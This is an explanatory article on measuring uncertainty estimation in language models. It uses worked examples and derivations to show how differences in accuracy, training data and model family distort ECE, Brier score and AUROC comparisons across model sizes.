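# How accuracy, training data and model family distort studies of uncertainty estimation across language model sizes

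## What a study of uncertainty and model size measures

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A program can use a good score to decide when to warn its user, pass a question to a person or decline to answer. Many researchers have asked whether these scores improve with model size, measured by parameter count, the number of values set during training. Developers tend to release models in families, groups of different sizes that share a name and generation, such as Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3. A study of size takes models of increasing parameter count (a size ladder), evaluates each model's confidence scores and looks for a trend.

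Published trends disagree, partly because accuracy, training data and developer often change from one rung of the ladder to the next.

### From a question to a score

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) illustrated their method with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose a model answers "James Monroe". How far should a user trust that answer before anyone checks it?

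One confidence estimate uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the tokens in the answer "James Monroe" can serve as a confidence score. In a popular variant, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and computes p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Kadavath and colleagues named this P(True).

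Confidence can also be estimated by sampling the model repeatedly. In the same illustration, five attempts at the question produce Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. Monroe appears once in five attempts, so its confidence is 0.2. More careful versions group the samples by meaning before counting, so that "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" count as the same answer. The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 beside its answer, which works even when the developer hides the probabilities. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers all of these methods and describes the usual next step, in which the system gives the answer if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise replies that it does not know.

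The source of the uncertainty estimate matters a good deal. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve models that take images as well as text. Of the stated confidences they could read, 80.7% were the maximum value, whether the answer was right or wrong. P(True) from the same models separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably better.

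A grader, which can be a rule, a program or a model, then marks the answer correct or incorrect. Monroe was the fifth president, so this answer is incorrect. Multiple-choice letters are easy to grade. For free text, *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure, which is to score the answer's similarity to a reference and mark it correct if the score passes a threshold. Accuracy is the share of answers that the grader marks correct. The study now has two numbers for each question, a confidence and a grade of 1 or 0, and every metric below summarises those pairs.

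### Ten answers scored by hand

| Answer | Confidence | Grade | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | correct | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | correct | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | correct | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | incorrect | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | correct | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | correct | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | incorrect | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | incorrect | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.2 | incorrect | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | incorrect | 0.04 |

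Accuracy is 5 out of 10.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the failure. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

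where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. At 0.9, three of four answers are correct, a gap of 0.15. At 0.6, two of four are correct, a gap of 0.10. At 0.2 none of the two is, a gap of 0.20. So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. Bins are a matter of convention. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, while ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use ten bins of equal width, so one shouldn't set an ECE from one study beside an ECE from the other.

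The Brier score is calculated without bins. It is the mean of the last column, 1.96 / 10 = 0.196, and lower is better. A model minimises its expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right. Always reporting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives five correct answers, three at 0.9 confidence and two at 0.6, and five incorrect answers, one at 0.9, two at 0.6 and two lower. These make 25 pairs. Each correct answer at 0.9 ranks above four incorrect ones and ties with one, scoring 4.5 points. Each correct answer at 0.6 ranks above two, ties with two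 and ranks below one, scoring 3. The total is 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 3 = 19.5, so AUROC is 19.5 / 25 = 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Changing the three confidence levels to 0.75, 0.5 and 0 reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.175. AUROC stays at 0.78 because the order of the answers doesn't change. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that no strictly increasing rescaling of confidence changes AUROC. If all ten answers instead have a confidence of 0.5, ECE is again zero because half of them are correct. But AUROC is 0.5, so the scores don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, even though they are perfectly calibrated on average.

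Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With the threshold at 0.9, the model in the table answers four questions and gets one wrong, for 40% coverage at 25% risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 doubles coverage to 80% and raises risk to 37.5%. Some studies set a maximum risk and report the largest coverage that stays within it. With a limit of 20%, this model could not answer any questions. Other studies report AURC, the area under the curve of risk against coverage, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better.

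### The claim that larger models know better what they know

Researchers had found that larger image classification networks were worse calibrated than smaller ones. But *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that, among language models of up to 11 billion parameters (11B), the larger ones were usually both more accurate and better calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave the claim its best-known form. They took four of the company's models, at 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters, with the same training set-up and 850 billion tokens of training text each. That is a cleaner ladder than most later studies have had. Against parameter count they plotted:

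- accuracy;
- ECE on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks;
- the Brier score and AUROC of P(True) on trivia, sentence completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and code;
- the AUROC of P(IK), short for "I know", a prediction that a further-trained copy of the model makes from the question alone, before any answer exists.

Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and so, mostly, did self-evaluation.

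The exceptions were arithmetic, word problems and code, where the Brier score did not fall as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues explain that the smallest models got almost everything wrong on these tasks, so a model could be well calibrated and get an excellent Brier score by always putting P(True) near zero. Low accuracy therefore made the small models look better, whereas the usual concern is that it makes them look worse.

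Researchers still make this claim. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and found a lower Brier score for the larger Claude or Gemini model within each generation, with the widest gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367). Seifi and colleagues conclude that "larger models know better when they are wrong" because the AUROC of P(True) rises from 0.66 at 2B to 0.75 at 26B–72B. In the same models, the AUROC of a score based on agreement among ten samples stays between 0.73 and 0.75. So even within one study, the trend depends on how the confidence is obtained.

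*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports no trend with model size. It compared five models on three sets of questions, using nine ways of scoring confidence. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as the 3B model Ministral-3, but the smaller model had the higher AUROC on academic questions (0.72 against 0.62, taking each model's best method) and medical questions (0.74 against 0.67). GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC on questions about common misconceptions (0.71 against 0.62). The comparison is a weak test of size because it covers only five models, each from a different family, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4.1's parameter count. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes a similar weakness in the favourable evidence, much of which comes from either models below 9B or proprietary models of undisclosed size.

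### What else changes along with size

A confound is something that differs between the groups under comparison, along with the thing of interest, and that also affects the outcome. If hospital A treats sicker patients than hospital B, its death rate reflects the patients as well as the doctors. For model size the picture looks roughly like this:

- size → accuracy → score
- size → how well confidence tracks correctness → score
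- training data and model family → accuracy and confidence → score

Most people who say that larger models know better what they know mean the middle line, but a plotted trend is the sum of all three lines.

A larger model can have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) simply because it is more accurate. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are always 100% confident. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.4 and 0.1, though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Shen found something similar when asking eleven models between 0.5B and 14B to state their confidence. The median stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both test sets, and ECE fell with size because accuracy rose towards a confidence level that hardly changed. I think *The Origins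 of Stochasticity* (2026) is mistaken to treat lower average uncertainty in larger, more accurate models as a sign of better calibration, since confidence and accuracy can both rise without agreeing any more closely.

Training data and model family are separate sources of distortion. Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12B models of identical architecture on different mixes of text. On the trivia test set, one model alone answered 650 questions correctly, and the other alone answered 826. Differences between families can be larger. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares four models of 7B to 9B from three families and finds that the information their confidence carries about correctness varies by a factor of almost two, and that accuracy does not predict this variation. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.84 across a series of models that starts with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B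 and ends with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Some of that rise may well come from size, but the plot alone can't show how much, because the model family changes too.

### Two questions behind one trend

Someone choosing a model for a help desk wants to know whether users of the larger model get more useful warnings, all things included. If the larger model makes fewer mistakes and can therefore answer more questions within the same error limit, that is a real benefit, and it would be odd to subtract it. Accuracy is one of the routes by which size does its work. (Statisticians call such a route a mediator and keep the word "confounder" for things like training data; the literature on language models often uses "confounder" for both.)

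A researcher who wants to know whether self-knowledge grows with scale has to test whether larger models estimate the uncertainty of their answers better than smaller models do at equal accuracy. Differences in accuracy would otherwise confound the comparison.

The answers can differ a lot. Across the twelve models of Seifi and colleagues, coverage at 20% risk runs from 0.20 to 0.61, which they put down largely to accuracies between 48.0% and 70.7%. AUROC runs only from 0.67 to 0.75. A user would notice the difference in coverage immediately, and it says rather little about self-knowledge. Shen's results on grade-school science questions show the same split within families:

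| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

The larger Gemma's stated confidence matches how often it is right far more closely than the smaller Gemma's does, but it doesn't help at all in identifying which answers are wrong. The larger Qwen improves on the smaller Qwen in both respects. ECE alone would miss this difference and show only that both families improve with size.

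Fewer studies compare models at equal accuracy, and their results support the claim less well. Yang and colleagues matched small and large models from the same families on accuracy, and in some settings this reversed the models' ranking by raw score in as many as 53% of comparisons. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three models, from 8B to 14B, only on questions where they agree, so all three have an accuracy of 54.3%. The Brier score on these questions gets worse with each step up in size, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

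The best early evidence that larger models are better at judging answers comes from an appendix to Kadavath and colleagues, who had models of each size judge answers written by models of every other size. Larger models were better judges of the same answers, and hence of the same share of correct ones. Judges of every size also found smaller models' answers easier to judge. A large model therefore has a harder task than a small one when each assesses its own answers, and a model's raw AUROC on its own answers reflects both how well it judges and how hard those answers are to judge. The study used four models from one developer, without the later training on human preferences that commercial chat models receive, so the result may not carry over to current models.

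Training data and model family complicate both questions only when someone attributes the results to size. A buyer choosing between two particular models can compare them directly, whether the better warnings come from more parameters, better text or a different developer. Claiming that the next, larger model will give better warnings because it is larger requires separating the effect of size from the effects of training data and model family.

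## How calibration scores change when accuracy rises

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and its accuracy is a. All its answers fall into one bin, with average confidence q and accuracy a, so

ECE = |a − q|

In the Brier score, each correct answer contributes (1 − q)² and each incorrect one q². Weighting these by their shares gives

Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

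Take two models of this kind, both with q = 0.9. One answers half of the questions correctly and the other answers 80% correctly.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The second model does far better on both calibration scores. In one sense this is fair, because 90% is closer to its actual accuracy. But the improvement comes entirely from answering more questions correctly, as it did for the two models in the previous section that were always 100% confident.

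The formulas that Yang and colleagues derive also show that a rise in accuracy can worsen ECE while improving the Brier score. As accuracy a rises, ECE falls only while a is below the confidence q, whereas the Brier score falls at any accuracy as long as q is above 0.5. At q = 0.6, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 doubles ECE from 0.10 to 0.20 but improves the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.20.

### When confidence varies from answer to answer

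Real confidence scores vary, so Yang and colleagues prove two more general propositions. Both assume that the two models have the same distribution of confidence on correct answers and the same distribution on incorrect answers, and differ only in accuracy. Mean confidence is μ1 on correct answers and μ0 on incorrect ones, with variances σ1² and σ0².

The average squared difference is then L1 = σ1² + (1 − μ1)² on correct answers and L0 = σ0² + μ0² on incorrect ones, and

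Brier = aL1 + (1 − a)L0 = L0 − a(L0 − L1)

This is linear in a. It decreases as a rises whenever incorrect answers have a higher average penalty than correct ones, which is usual because overconfident models give many of their errors high confidence.

ECE needs a further condition, that confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin that contains answers. Every gap then has the same sign, the absolute values drop out, and the weighted gaps add up to mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence is aμ1 + (1 − a)μ0, so

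ECE = aμ1 + (1 − a)μ0 − a = μ0 − a(1 − μ1 + μ0)

The bracket is 1 minus the difference between mean confidence on correct answers and mean confidence on incorrect ones. Each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by a full point if the two means are equal, and by half a point if they are 0.9 and 0.4. Extra accuracy therefore lowers ECE most in the models whose confidence carries the least information about errors.

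The ten answers scored by hand in the previous section have μ1 = 0.78 and μ0 = 0.50, and confidence exceeds accuracy at all three levels. The formula gives 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.14, the same ECE as the bin-by-bin calculation. Keeping both distributions fixed and changing only accuracy produces this:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.284 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.196 |
| 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.171 |
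| 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.120 |

AUROC is 0.78 in every row. ECE stops falling at 60% accuracy because the answers with 0.6 confidence are then correct 60% of the time. At higher accuracy, these answers are correct more often than their confidence implies, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widens again.

### Where the formulas stop holding

If a model's confidence is below its accuracy in every bin, ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, so it rises with accuracy as fast as it falls for an overconfident model. The Brier score gets worse as accuracy rises only when correct answers have larger squared errors than incorrect ones, which requires low confidence on both. Higher accuracy can therefore improve a mildly underconfident model's Brier score while making its ECE worse, as in the last row of the table.

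Calibrated models break the premise itself. A calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so a = aμ1 + (1 − a)μ0, and solving for a gives

a = μ0 / (1 − μ1 + μ0)

A given pair of mean confidences, μ1 on correct answers and μ0 on incorrect ones, is compatible with calibration at only one accuracy, unless the model has perfect foresight (μ1 = 1 and μ0 = 0). If any other calibrated model becomes more accurate, at least one of these means must change for it to stay calibrated. For example, a model that gives every answer 0.5 confidence and is right half the time must raise its confidence to 0.8 if its accuracy rises to 0.8.

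The formulas give the change in a score when accuracy rises but confidence on right and wrong answers stays the same. This assumption excludes models whose confidence adjusts as their answers improve, which is what people have in mind when they credit larger models with better self-knowledge. Yang and colleagues call the assumption a limit case that real models need not satisfy, and data are needed to check whether it holds.

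### Eleven models with nearly the same stated confidence

Shen has the clearest data on small models asked to state their confidence. The study covers Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at 1B, 3B and 8B. Each model answered 1,271 test questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and 617 from TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point towards wrong options. One prompt asked for both an answer letter and a whole number for confidence.

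Before running any model, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA items in the study, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shuffling the options removed the problem. Without shuffling, any model that tended to choose the first option would have had inflated accuracy and probably a lower ECE.

The Qwen2.5 models give the longest ladder within one generation:

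| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

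ECE on the science questions falls by a factor of more than twenty, while AUROC reaches only 0.655. Shen attributes the fall in ECE to accuracy rising towards a stated confidence that hardly changes with model size.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE add up to its mean confidence, so the published figures allow a rough check of how much confidence varies. Across all 22 combinations of model and task, accuracy ranges from 22.4% to 91.8%, but the sum stays between 79% and 98%. Gemma 3 comes closest to constant confidence. From 1B to 12B, its accuracy on ARC rises by 63.7 percentage points and its ECE falls by 61.9 points.

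An even better check is to compare the same model on two tests, which holds size constant. The 12B Gemma model is 22.1 points less accurate on TruthfulQA than on ARC, and its ECE is 19.4 points higher. For the 7B Qwen model, accuracy is 18.7 points lower and ECE is 16.8 points higher. Only the questions differed between the two tests, yet ECE changed by nearly as much as accuracy.

Qwen is an exception to this pattern between 1.5B and 3B. Its accuracy on ARC rises by 8.5 points, but its ECE also rises, from 0.210 to 0.229, which suggests that the 3B model's stated confidence is higher than the 1.5B model's. Stated confidence is therefore only roughly constant across sizes, and it varies more in some families than in others.

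Both tasks are multiple choice, and every model ran in a compressed version on a laptop. The smallest Llama model's results are also doubtful because it often didn't follow the required format. Shen included answers without a readable confidence when calculating accuracy but not ECE, so that model's two scores are based on somewhat different sets of answers.

### What rescaling repairs

If a model is overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, a researcher can correct most of the error afterwards. Platt scaling, a standard method, first converts confidence to log-odds, logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)). It then multiplies by a slope s, adds a shift b and converts back with the inverse function σ:

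new confidence = σ(s × logit(c) + b)

Shen fitted s and b separately for each model and task, using 200 questions that were not in the test set. For the 0.5B Qwen model on ARC, this reduced ECE from 0.497 to 0.022, about the same as the 14B model's 0.023 before rescaling. ECE presumably fell because the small model's rescaled confidence is close to its 34% accuracy for nearly every answer. Rescaling did not make that confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC is still 0.522.

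Rescaling can't change AUROC here because every fitted slope in the study was positive, so the answers stay in the same order, as they did when the ten hand-scored answers were rescaled. Two hundred graded questions were enough to close the calibration gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models, but the gap in discrimination remains.

Some rescaling methods leave ECE dependent on accuracy. Temperature scaling, probably the best-known method, divides the log-odds by a single number T and has no shift. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds, so it stays above 0.5 after the division. If every confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy, a, is below 0.5, ECE must stay above 0.5 − a at any temperature. For the 0.5B Qwen model on TruthfulQA, this lower bound is 0.276, and the best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached the limit of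 the search.

Comparing model sizes after temperature scaling can still penalise small models for low accuracy. For Gemma 3 on ARC, the 1B model has an ECE of 0.262 after temperature scaling, and the 12B model has an ECE of 0.050. After Platt scaling, the figures are 0.030 and 0.051, so the 1B model scores slightly better.

### Accuracy gaps and ECE gaps

Yang and colleagues looked for the same dependence in models of up to 120B. They compared eight pairs, of which three were different-sized models from the same family and five were the same model with more or less reasoning before it answers. The eight pairs and five test sets give 40 averages, across which differences in accuracy and differences in ECE have a correlation of −0.670 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The more accurate model in a pair tends to have the lower ECE, and the ECE gap tends to be wider when the accuracy gap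 is wider.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it may look, mainly because it would also appear if more accurate models really did have better confidence. Also, only 15 of the 40 points compare sizes, and the same few models recur throughout. Individual pairs of models are more informative, because Yang and colleagues also reweight the more accurate model's answers to match the other model's accuracy.

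On the trivia set TriviaQA, for example, Llama 3.1 8B is 59.9% accurate and has an ECE of 0.299 for stated confidence, while the 70B model is 79.1% accurate and has an ECE of 0.189. When the 70B model's results are reweighted to 59.9% accuracy, its ECE rises to 0.295, which removes almost all of its advantage over the 8B model.

On FreshQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, the larger model can have a higher ECE than the smaller one from the start. Confidence in this case is the share of ten sampled answers that match the first answer.

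| Models | ECE, smaller model | ECE, larger model | ECE, larger model at the smaller one's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 0.244 | 0.299 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.184 |

The raw increases look similar, but the last column shows that higher accuracy had opposite effects on the two models. It hid part of the 72B Qwen model's overconfidence, whereas it raised the 70B Llama model's ECE, as expected when answers are correct more often than their confidence implies.

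### Lower uncertainty and better calibration

*The Origins of Stochasticity* uses a different method to argue that larger models tend to be better calibrated. It tests Qwen3 at 1.7B and 4B and Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B on trivia, grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval), with and without written reasoning before the answer. It plots each model's accuracy against its average uncertainty, measured by four scores based on agreement among repeated answers. Larger models generally have higher accuracy and lower uncertainty, which the paper calls an empirical scaling law and takes as evidence of better calibration.

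Lower uncertainty improves calibration only if the model was underconfident to begin with, or if its accuracy rises by more than its confidence. Suppose average confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Uncertainty (one minus confidence) halves from 0.4 to 0.2, but average overconfidence grows from 0.10 to 0.25.

The paper also reports ECE for the same four scores. Across two model families, three tasks and two ways of answering, these scores give 48 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The larger model has the higher ECE in 24 of them.

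Which model is better calibrated depends partly on the task and model family. On trivia questions answered without reasoning, the larger model has the lower ECE in all eight comparisons. On maths problems answered without reasoning, the larger Llama model has the higher ECE on all four scores. The larger Qwen model also has the higher ECE on all four scores for programming problems with reasoning, with BSDetector's ECE rising from 0.250 to 0.495. Some of the other differences are well under a percentage point, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the exact count of 24 means little. But if calibration generally improved with size, the larger model should have had the lower ECE in clearly more than half of the comparisons.

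*The Origins of Stochasticity* also contains an unusually pure case of the reversed sign. One of its other scores is the probability of the entire generated text. When the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning on GSM8K, this score is the product of a great many token probabilities and is apparently close to zero for right and wrong answers alike. With q = 0, the two formulas at the start of this section both reduce to a. The reported ECE is 0.694 for the 1.7B model and 0.824 for the 4B model, and the corresponding Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.689 and 0.821. Both metrics are in effect measuring accuracy, so the 4B model looks worse calibrated because it solves more problems.

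### The opposite trend in image classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) re-examined the earlier finding that larger networks are worse calibrated, using 180 image classifiers from 16 families. After temperature scaling had removed most of the overconfidence, the larger models in most families, which were more accurate, had slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones.

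Higher accuracy probably failed to lower ECE because temperature scaling had already brought average confidence close to accuracy, leaving little overconfidence for extra accuracy to offset. This explanation fits Minderer and colleagues' comparison of models from one family, BiT, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate, but for one of the smaller networks ECE after temperature scaling stayed almost the same, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively.

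On artificially corrupted images, the size trend reversed in most families, and larger models had lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models' calibration is more robust to unfamiliar data. The accuracy effect may again explain part of the reversal. They had fitted the temperatures on clean images, so confidence could again exceed accuracy on corrupted ones, and the larger models lost less accuracy there. The Brier score was so closely linked to accuracy that they also plotted each model's score minus the value that a straight-line fit predicted from its error rate.

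Accuracy also affects ECE when a model is perfectly calibrated. A bin holds a limited number of answers, so its observed accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, and these differences raise ECE. They are largest when true accuracy is near 50%. In a bin of ten answers, the expected difference is about 0.12 when confidence and true accuracy are both 50%, and about 0.07 when both are 90%.

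This error grows with the number of bins, because each bin holds fewer answers. Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate BiT models could have a lower or higher ECE than the less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. Language model studies often use far smaller test sets. HumanEval has 164 problems, which gives about sixteen answers per bin when they are spread evenly over ten bins, so a difference of a few hundredths in ECE between a weak and a strong model may be due to the binning alone.

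## How AUROC changes when accuracy rises

ECE and the Brier score depend directly on accuracy, so researchers who compare model sizes often use AUROC instead. AUROC compares a model's confidence on its correct answers with its confidence on its incorrect ones, regardless of how many answers each group contains.

The ten answers scored by hand earlier formed 25 pairs that scored 19.5 points, for an AUROC of 0.78. Duplicating every correct answer raises accuracy from 50% to 67% and gives 50 pairs that score 39 points, so AUROC is still 0.78. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common score for detecting errors, does change with the error rate, since even random confidence gets an AUPR roughly equal to that rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that a higher AUPR can therefore mean better detection or simply more errors.

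In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) argue that AUROC effectively normalises differences in accuracy. They imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but gives a confidence of 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every incorrect one. The first model has the better ECE (0 against 0.4), but the second has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5), and an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never loses money.

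### Which errors disappear

A better model correctly answers some questions that a weaker one got wrong. Those answers move from the incorrect group to the correct group, which can change the distribution of confidence in both.

Suppose the model behind the ten answers corrects one error and keeps all its confidence scores. Accuracy is 60% whichever error it corrects, but AUROC is not the same:

| Error corrected | AUROC afterwards |
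|---|---|
| Answer 4, at 0.9 confidence | 0.917 |
| Answer 7, at 0.6 confidence | 0.750 |
| Answer 9, at 0.2 confidence | 0.625 |

Correcting a confident error raises AUROC, because that error ranked level with or above every correct answer. AUROC falls if answer 9 is corrected instead, since its confidence was already low. Confidence would more realistically rise with the correction, but even if answer 9 becomes correct and its confidence rises to 0.9, AUROC is 0.75, still below the original 0.78. The model has improved and its higher confidence is justified, but AUROC is lower because one of the two errors that were easiest to spot is gone.

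Calibration doesn't prevent this. Here are three perfectly calibrated models, each answering 1,000 questions:

| Model | Higher-confidence answers | Lower-confidence answers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 at 0.9 (450 correct) | 500 at 0.5 (250 correct) | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Large A | 500 at 0.95 (475 correct) | 500 at 0.85 (425 correct) | 0.900 | 0.639 |
| Large B | 800 at 0.99 (792 correct) | 200 at 0.5 (100 correct) | 0.892 | 0.907 |

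With only two levels of confidence, AUROC is 0.5 plus half of the following difference: the share of correct answers at the higher level minus the share of incorrect answers at that level. For the small model the shares are 450/700 and 50/300, so AUROC is 0.738. The shares are 475/900 and 25/100 for Large A, and 792/892 and 8/108 for Large B.

The two large models have almost the same accuracy, and both have an ECE of zero, but they improve on different questions. If Large A's lower-confidence half contains the same questions as the small model's, errors there fall from 250 to 75, and this accounts for most of the errors that Large A eliminates. Large A's low-confidence answers are now only slightly less accurate than its others. Large B is almost always right on 300 of the small model's low-confidence questions but still guesses at the other 200. Nearly all of its errors are among those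 low-confidence guesses.

For any calibrated model, AUROC follows from two quantities. One is accuracy, a. The other is D, the average gap in confidence between two answers drawn at random:

AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4a(1 − a))

This follows from comparing two answers drawn at random, with confidences c and c′, where c is the higher. The chance that only the first is correct is c(1 − c′), and the chance that only the second is correct is c′(1 − c). These chances differ by c − c′, which averages D over all pairs. The chance that exactly one of the two answers is correct is 2a(1 − a), and dividing D by this gives 2 × AUROC − 1.

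As accuracy rises above 50%, the denominator shrinks, which pushes AUROC up. But a calibrated model's confidence must rise with its accuracy, and scores crowded near 1 have less room to differ, so D tends to shrink too. From the small model to Large A, the denominator falls from 0.84 to 0.36, but D falls proportionally more, from 0.20 to 0.05, so AUROC falls. In Large B, D falls only to 0.157.

A user is still better off with Large A, even though its AUROC is 0.1 lower than the small model's. If each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, the small model gets 10% of those answers wrong and Large A gets 5% wrong.

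### What an ideal judge can achieve

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, gives a more exact account for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a question has options A and B, and the model receives one noisy piece of evidence, x, which favours B when positive and A when negative. The value of x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d′/2 when B is right and −d′/2 when A is right. The distance between the two means, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the strength of the evidence.

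A model without a preference for either option answers B when x is above zero and A when it is below. Its accuracy is

a = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the area to the left of z under the standard normal curve φ. Evidence further from zero makes an answer more likely to be correct. With t as the distance of x from zero, the probability of being correct is 1 / (1 + exp(−d′t)), and an ideal judge reports exactly that as its confidence.

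AUROC is then the chance that t is larger for a random correct answer than for a random incorrect one. Among correct answers, t has density φ(t − d′/2) / a. The chance that an incorrect answer has weaker evidence than t is (Φ(t + d′/2) − a) / (1 − a). Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of t gives

AUROC = 1 / (a(1 − a)) × ∫₀^∞ φ(t − d′/2) × (Φ(t + d′/2) − a) dt

Evaluating the integral numerically produces this table, with the first row as the limit when there is no evidence at all:

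| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Every row describes a judge that makes perfect use of its evidence. The AUROCs differ only because the evidence does.

The result goes back to a 2003 analysis by Galvin and colleagues of judgments about one's own decisions. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, credit them with proving that this kind of AUROC depends on both d′ and the judge's threshold for choosing between the two answers. A model biased towards option A can therefore have a different AUROC from an unbiased model with equally good evidence. Fleming and Lau explain the lowest row intuitively. Someone who answers at chance gets half the questions right by luck, and introspection cannot distinguish those answers from the wrong ones.

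In Shen's results, the 1B and 12B Gemma models both had an AUROC of about 0.51 on grade-school science questions, but only the 12B model's score shows a failure of confidence estimation. The questions usually have four options, and the 1B model did about as well as guessing would. If it was mostly guessing, it had little information about which of its answers were right, so its AUROC isn't evidence of poor confidence estimation. The 12B model got 89% right, so it had information about the questions, but its stated confidence reflected almost none of it.

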